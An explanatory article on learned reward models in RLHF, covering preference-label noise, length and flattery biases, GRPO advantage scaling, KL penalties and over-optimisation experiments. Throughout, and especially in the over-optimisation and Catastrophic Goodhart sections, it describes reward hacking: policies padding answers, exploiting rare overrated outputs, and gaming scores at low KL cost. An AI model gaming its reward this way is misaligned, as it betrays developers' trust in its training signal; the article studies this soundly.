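# Learned reward models for chat and instruction following: noise, exploitation and mixing with rule-based rewards

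## How a chat model is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained on the second model's scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method from 2017 work on agents that played Atari games to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for chat, and then to ChatGPT, whose release made the technique widely known.

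After only its first stage of training, a language model continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Developers usually begin those later stages with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning follows, using whole answers that the model itself has written.

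### Why a program cannot score every answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its reward, a number assigned to each answer. For some prompts, a short program can compute the reward. If a user asks for 17 × 24, the program can extract the final number from the model's answer and return 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. Unit tests can score computer code in the same way. A reward that a program computes like this is called a rule-based reward.

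Lambert's book gives two sample replies to the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, proposes a single practice run and suggests choosing the one or two points that people should remember. Many readers will prefer the second, though some panicking people would rather have the first. There is no answer key to check the replies against, and although a program could count the words or search for an expression of sympathy, a bad reply can pass both checks. Such prompts are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of preferences about writing, puts writing tasks at over 40% of interactions with language models.

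For prompts of this kind, developers use another model to score the responses. Any reward that comes from a model is a model-based reward, and the classic example is the score from the reward model in RLHF.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore now get some or all of their labels from models.

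The reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and response together and outputs a single number as a score. Developers usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned chat model and add a layer that converts its internal state at the last token into that score.

To tie scores to preferences, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

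P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose the warm reply to the panicking speaker scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the warm reply. Equal scores would give 50%. Training makes the labels in the data as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss on this pair is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the warm reply and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the blunt one. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data, since more passes tend to make the model memorise its pairs.

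The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also has no term for truth or usefulness. The reward model estimates which response a labeller would pick, so its scores can reflect whatever influenced the labellers' choices, as well as their mistakes and disagreements.

### The training loop

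Reinforcement learning can start once there is a reward model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the responses it writes for scoring are called rollouts. In each training step, the policy writes several rollouts for every prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next step uses the updated policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each and trained for 200 steps, so even this fairly small run required more than 100,000 scored responses. No team of labellers could keep up with that, so the reward model has to score text that no labeller has seen.

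The raw score is a poor basis for updating the policy, because some prompts draw higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how far a response's reward lies above or below the normal reward for that prompt. Early RLHF relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains an extra model to predict the normal reward. This brings the number of models held in memory to four (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it drops the extra model and instead estimates the normal reward from the policy's own rollouts on the same prompt.

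Suppose the policy writes four replies to the panicking speaker, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0, so the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update makes the first reply more probable and the last two less probable, without reinforcing or discouraging the second. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the first reply scored well for its practical advice but happened to open with "Okay", the update reinforces "Okay" as strongly as the advice.

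Subtracting the mean also cancels the reward for anything the four replies have in common. A habit that appears in all of them can no longer raise one reply's advantage over another's, but training doesn't discourage it either.

The standard formula goes one step further and divides by the spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*MDP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on prompts that carry several instructions at once, uses this version as its baseline. With the four scores above, the standard deviation is about 0.61 and the advantages become +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. A group that scores 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 gets exactly the same advantages. Yet by the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the best reply to the worst with a probability of 82% in the first group and 51% in the second. Dividing by the spread gives a near-tie the same weight as a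 clear win, even though such a small difference in a learned score may be only error. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out. Lambert reports the same complaint from work on checkable tasks, but also reports a drawback of dropping the division, which is that training then gives less weight to hard questions on which only one or two attempts succeed.

If a program scores the four answers instead and marks them all correct, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group contributes no learning signal. A reward model returns a decimal number and seldom produces an exact tie, so the policy keeps changing on almost every prompt, including those where its replies are equally good.

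### The KL penalty

Most RLHF runs include a restraint. The developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every response and grows as they come apart. For a single response, a common estimate gives

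penalised reward = reward − β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy now assigns a reply a log-probability of −40 where the reference model had −50. The policy has become about 22,000 times more likely to write that reply. With β at 0.05, the penalty takes 0.5 off its reward. (GRPO normally puts the penalty into the training objective and leaves the reward itself untouched, but the purpose is the same.)

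The penalty has this purpose because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores are most reliable on text that resembles them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation drives a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as signs that a run has gone wrong. The reference model would almost never produce such text, so the penalty on it is heavy.

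The penalty measures distance from the reference model, regardless of quality, so it penalizes a real improvement that the reference model would rarely have written as much as an equally rare exploit. It barely penalizes a bad habit that the reference model already had, such as flattering the user. Lambert describes the penalty as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026, while *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO set its coefficient β to zero. That paper concerns rewards from programs. A program that checks the answer to 17 × 24 stays just as accurate however far the policy drifts, whereas a reward model may become less accurate.

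### Four kinds of reward

Developers can replace the reward model with another source of scores without changing the rest of the training loop. In practice, they choose among four sources.

| Kind of reward | Where the score comes from | Who or what decides that a response is good |
|---|---|---|
| Program | An answer match, a unit test, a word count | Whoever wrote the check and the answer key |
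| Reward model | One number from a model fitted to preference pairs | The labellers, so far as the fitted model reproduces their choices |
| Judge | A verdict or mark from a language model that reads the response | The judge model, under instructions from its developers |
| Judge with a rubric | A language model checks the response against a written list | The author of the list chooses the criteria; the judge decides whether the response meets them |

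A judge can be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt. Lambert reprints the judge instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Length may still affect the verdict despite the instruction, and the prompt leaves the meaning of "depth" to the model.

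A rubric narrows that freedom. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, and the rubric's first criterion is that the response contain exactly five distinct artefacts. Two judges should rarely disagree about that. But Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They still use reward models for counselling and fiction because preferences can carry information that nobody has managed to put into words. The same property makes a reward model hard to inspect, since it gives a score such as 1.2 without reasons, whereas a developer can read a rubric and notice a missing criterion.

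Rewards computed by programs also have flaws. An answer check gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up working, as Wang, Tian and colleagues observe in their survey of reward hacking. This flaw is narrow and easy to describe, because the program simply does not check the working. With the three model-based rewards, developers often learn where the errors are only after the policy has exploited them.

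### How anyone can tell that training has gone wrong

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which a higher reward no longer means a better response. A policy can reach it by reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting its errors rather than by improving the response. Wang, Tian and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when the true objective gets worse, while Baldo and colleagues also use it when a policy's score rises but its responses do not improve.

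Neither is the same as overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes them by noting that an over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the reward, but the reward was never quite the right quantity. Testing the policy on new prompts therefore won't expose the problem if the same reward model scores the responses, because those scores will probably rise too.

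To check for reward hacking, developers usually track the reward alongside a measure of quality that plays no part in training, such as human ratings or a benchmark with its own scoring. Baldo and colleagues treat a falling benchmark score combined with a rising reward-model score as the sign of reward hacking. Researchers who compare the two at many points in training can plot how measured quality changes, typically rising and then falling.

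Counting a known symptom is easier but gives weaker evidence. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports such counts for creative writing. A model trained by GRPO on an ordinary reward model wrote responses with a mean length of 1,872, including 417 of superfluous explanation, which is text that justifies or praises the piece it follows. For a model with supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 1,251 and 125. Superfluous explanation thus made up 22% of the GRPO model's responses, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned model, and it is hard to see what reader would want it. These figures measure length, so they don't show whether the stories themselves were better or worse.

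The test detects only a decline in quality, so it also misses cases where quality stays flat while the reward climbs. In those cases, the policy may be learning only how to get higher scores from the reward model.

The independent measure can also be wrong. If a benchmark's judge and the reward model both favour long answers, both scores rise together and the training run looks healthy. The benchmark score may also fall because the judge penalises something that readers would not notice as a fault. The counselling benchmark that Baldo and colleagues use is scored by a language model, so they had two other judges rate the conversations again. Human experts do not settle the matter either, since the same paper cites a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

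## Noise and bias in preference labels and reward models

People who label the same pair of responses often choose differently. If two labellers chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers OpenAI screened to produce InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Anthropic chose these workers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with its model and did not filter them by the quality of their labels.

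Later agreement figures are mostly lower. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports an average of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters agreed on 57.6% of comparisons of emotional conversations. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of short stories, and any two of them agreed on the better story 51.9% of the time.

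One likely reason is that the comparisons have become closer. The students chose between stories by strong models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. An earlier study used the same rating scale on stories by people and by much weaker models, and its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60 (1 would be perfect), compared with about 0.27 for the students. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found a similar spread within a single project. Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, and was lowest when the least proficient labellers made the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same policy. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing samples from the same policy, because an advantage ranks a policy's own rollouts against each other.

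### Carelessness, taste and unclear prompts

An agreement rate can't be used to tell why people disagree. Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

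We would expect 68% agreement if everyone had a fixed preference and reported it wrongly 20% of the time, since both reports would be right with a probability of 0.64 and both wrong with a probability of 0.04. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" also counts as a change, so 20% is only a rough guide to how often people misreport their preferences.

Much of the remaining disagreement has identifiable reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had labelled each pair. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everybody had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out the causes, and often found more than one.

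| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a database prompt and waits for a command. Both interpretations are reasonable. Carelessness appears mostly in the last row, where some annotators missed a mistake or thought it unimportant. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs independently.

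*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also attributes most of the disagreement among its student raters to taste. The students worked at a steady pace, and each one's overall choice tended to follow particular qualities, such as engagement and authenticity for two of them. But they rated all the qualities of a pair in one sitting, so a vague overall impression could have influenced every rating and produced the same consistency. They also had to pick a winner even when they had no preference. The paper cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed as evidence that they could recognise a clear difference, but seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60.

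Expert raters also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists marked 360 model responses to mental health prompts on eight factors. They shared a detailed rubric and had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences. Even so, the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, one psychiatrist described asking first whether a response could hurt someone, while another cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help.

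Part of the gap arose because one psychiatrist marked more strictly than another. When the more lenient one gave a response 4 out of 5 for its handling of boundaries and disclaimers, the stricter one gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. A strict marker can still prefer the same response in every pair as a lenient one, so unreliable marks don't necessarily produce conflicting preference labels. But the stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of all responses a 2 on that factor, which leaves hardly any ranking for a reward model to learn.

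Some labels may express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting is in a similar position. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their original answer if asked again, so a repeat test would miss the misunderstanding. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That result concerns ratings of contested content, and the researchers expect preferences to be more stable where one response is clearly better.

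The best way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true answer, estimates how reliable each annotator is, and weights the training data accordingly. This makes sense when annotators disagree through carelessness, but if they differ in taste, an annotator with unusual but consistent preferences will look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues instead keep every annotator's label and train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores, which can represent divided opinion.

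### Random errors shrink the gap between scores

Suppose that 90% of people would prefer response A to response B, and that carelessness flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that corresponds to a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The gap is 2.20 for the true 90% preference for A over B, and 1.05 for the 74% preference in the noisy labels. A reward model that fits the noisy labels perfectly has less than half the true gap, but it still scores A above B. The order stays correct as long as noise flips fewer than half of the labels.

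Taking the majority of several labels per pair reduces noise. If each label independently favours A with a probability of 74%, a majority of three favours A about 83% of the time. In OpenAI's summarisation work, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce a similar increase. If labellers and researchers each had an 83% chance of picking the better summary, a single labeller would agree with a researcher 72% of the time and a majority of three about 78%. Three labellers with independent tastes would produce the same improvement, though, so these figures don't show whether the disagreements came from mistakes or differences in taste.

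Averaging removes little noise from a pair with few labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a toy example with three possible responses, one worth 1 and the other two worth 0. The dataset compares the good response with one of the bad ones 1,000 times and with the other only once. That single label has a 27% chance of favouring the bad response. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two fitted scores widens, so training to completion makes the gap infinite in the wrong direction, and the policy chooses a worthless response. The paper's method gradually replaces the hard labels with the reward model's own probabilities, which keeps a single label from producing an extreme score. Unlike the toy model, a real reward model shares information between similar pairs, so the danger should be greatest for kinds of response that are rare in its data.

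Reward models can also be too confident about response pairs that people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on such scores will learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

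### A length bias can reverse the order

A bias raises a response's score in every comparison where the response has the favoured feature. Suppose a short answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a long one, so that 62% of people would choose it on its merits. The long answer has 200 more words, and the reward model has learned to add 0.4 for every extra 100 words, so the long answer gains 0.8 and wins by 0.3. If the labels contain the same bias, collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

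Bias also builds up during training, while noise mostly averages out. Over 100,000 rollouts, the mean of independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.003. Averaging does not shrink a 0.05 bonus for length, and the policy can get that bonus on almost any prompt.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that labels tend to favour longer responses, but their own data show that individual preferences vary considerably. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. A reward model that gives each response a single score must apply the same net preference for length to every user.

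In *Writing-Zero*, the model trained with an ordinary reward model wrote longer stories than the fine-tuned model, and superfluous explanation accounted for 47% of the extra length. This suggests that bias in a reward model can lead a policy to pad its responses.

People do not always reward length, either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, stories by DeepSeek-R1 were 95 words longer than those by DeepSeek-V3, but length did not predict which story the students preferred. Sentence length was a better predictor. The longer a story's sentences were than its rival's, the fewer votes it tended to get, with a correlation of −0.59. We can't tell from this correlation whether the students were biased or judging well, since better writing may also have shorter sentences. A cleaner test would pad or trim an answer without changing its content.

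Responses can also score too highly for other features, such as flattery or personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the model had ordinary instructions to use stored facts about participants where relevant, participants chose the response that used those facts in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9%. Automatic evaluators, including off-the-shelf reward models, chose the personalised response substantially more often than participants did.

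### How training magnifies noise

Random errors do more harm when training selects the highest scores. Suppose a policy writes 16 rollouts for a prompt, and each rollout's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The rollout with the highest score usually has both above-average quality and an error in its favor. On average, its score is about 2.5 above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.25 above the mean, and the rest of the difference is error.

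Selection still helps in this example. Someone who could see quality directly would pick a response 1.77 above the mean, so choosing by score achieves about 70% of the possible gain. More generally, the share of a lead that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the rollouts become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.5, the share drops from a half to a fifth. GRPO learns from all 16 rollouts, not just the best one, but it gives the largest positive advantage to the rollout with the highest score, so the same discount applies. The reward model also gives identical text the same score at every step, so a policy that repeats an overrated response receives the same undeserved reward each time.

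Errors matter most in near-ties if the training algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Four rollouts with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same as for scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2. If the reward model's scores are typically off by 0.1, the order of the near-tied rollouts is close to random, yet it changes the policy as much as gaps of a whole point would. Without the division, their advantages would be a hundred times smaller than those for scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2.

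### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of labelled pairs that it ranks in the same order as the labels. Noise in the labels limits this accuracy. If people misreport their preferences 20% of the time, a reward model that always predicted the true preference would match only 80% of the labels. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% on pairs where participants had a strong preference, compared with 59.6% for a prompted judge and an average of 58.8% for ready-made reward models.

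Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little random noise in the preferences badly damaged reward models. The effect on the policy is harder to predict, because a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. Scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, served as the gold reward, which stands in for true human preference.

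They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many pairs came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but gave the policy's responses nearly equal scores. The table shows three of these six and the gold reward. Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt spread. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring it.

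| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on existing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even when improvement was measured by the gold reward. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model could improve the policy more than training on the gold reward directly. Across the six reward models, the policy's improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The exact correlations deserve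 little weight because there were so few reward models and one of them was built to be an extreme case.

The size of a policy update depends on the advantage, which reflects the gaps between reward scores, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one excellent response far above the rest. This model can train a policy quickly if the policy already writes that response occasionally.

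The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others and does not rescale the differences. Dividing by the standard deviation would spread the squeezed scores out again. This would do no harm here because the scores are in the right order, unlike the near-ties of an ordinary reward model.

High variance does not protect against reward hacking. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on learned reward models than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and it could then fall. The worst reward models had high accuracy on existing pairs but low accuracy on the policy's own responses, like the one in the table's second row. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

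The same team then trained several policies on four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Training on it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the largest rise in gold reward. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied by policy, so a developer can't choose one from a leaderboard alone and also has to try it on the policy it will train.

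## Over-optimisation measured against a stand-in for human preference

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing how good a policy's responses are at many points in training. Human ratings are too expensive for this, because the differences between points are small and each measurement takes many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces the human raters with a large reward model. Its score, the gold reward, is defined as the true reward, so the researchers could check at any point whether training against a smaller reward model was still improving the policy. Later studies of remedies for over-optimisation have reused this design.

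### A large reward model labels the data

The gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the response with the higher gold reward. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised policies with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters against these smaller reward models, and recorded the gold reward throughout without optimising for it.

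They compared two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Picking still changes which responses come out at the end, and the usual formula for the KL divergence from the policy's ordinary output is

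KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The best of 1,000 responses has a KL divergence of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 has one of 10.0.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold reward was 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring response was about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, with a score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold reward went back up to 0.55. The gold reward fluctuates like this on single prompts, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly, flattens and then falls as the number of responses grows, while the reward model's own score keeps rising.

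### The two curves

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the average gold reward:

best of n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero on this scale. α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they diminish. Both have different values for the two methods.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling (these coefficients are invented). The gold reward is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and zero at d = 4, where the chosen response is no better on average than the first one the policy wrote. The reward model has to choose from about 150 responses to reach d = 2, and from about 24 million to reach d = 4.

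The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses and before running the experiment with up to 60,000.

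Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before the gold reward improved, and also before it declined. This makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing methods. Some of the divergence may be unrelated to quality, since a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the learned reward, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold reward.

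### Why the gold reward falls

Independent random error can't explain the decline if quality and error are both normally distributed. In that case, a fixed share of every gain in score is real quality, as in the earlier example of picking the best of 16 rollouts, so the gold reward would grow more slowly than the learned reward but never fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. They give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers longer than the length at which this was true. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would do. The fitted curves measure only the size of the decline, so this explanation of β remains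 an interpretation.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With a larger reward model, the gold reward was higher and declined more slowly. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller β. The policy's size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

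With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, they prove that

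gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and carry no information about any others. Even if the suitable responses were ranked perfectly, a policy could only pick the best one, and the best of m normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, so the largest useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

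To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward from best-of-n sampling closely followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that line, achieving the same improvement again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in log M fits almost as well and gives 150 million, which is still far more than anyone would pay people to label.

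### What a KL penalty can't prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the learned reward at any given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold-reward curve, as stopping the run early would have done. A penalty of the right strength can still save a run from collapse, but choosing that strength, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

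*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case in which the penalty fails completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The argument concerns the tail of the reward error, or how quickly huge errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

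Suppose that a response from the reference model has a probability of 1/t² of being overrated by more than t points. One response in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points, and the average error among these responses is 2,000 points. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise matches the reference model earns about 20 points more reward on average, yet its KL divergence is only 0.08. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.004. The penalty can be even smaller if the errors are more extreme. A policy that writes responses overrated by more than 100,000 points once in 10,000 times gains the same 20 points at a KL divergence of about 0.001. In both cases, at least 99% of the policy's responses are exactly as good as before, and the others may be worthless.

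With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), both policies have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in reward. They also prove that in this case, relaxing the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without limit, but only if quality has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that the errors are independent of quality in practice.

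Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random strings of tokens and responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and add about 0.02 points of reward.

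The theorem shows that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training would find them. The argument is best taken as a warning about future rewards with a few enormous errors. It also doesn't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with present rewards, since the KL penalty alone can't account for that if independence fails.

### Bounding the reward

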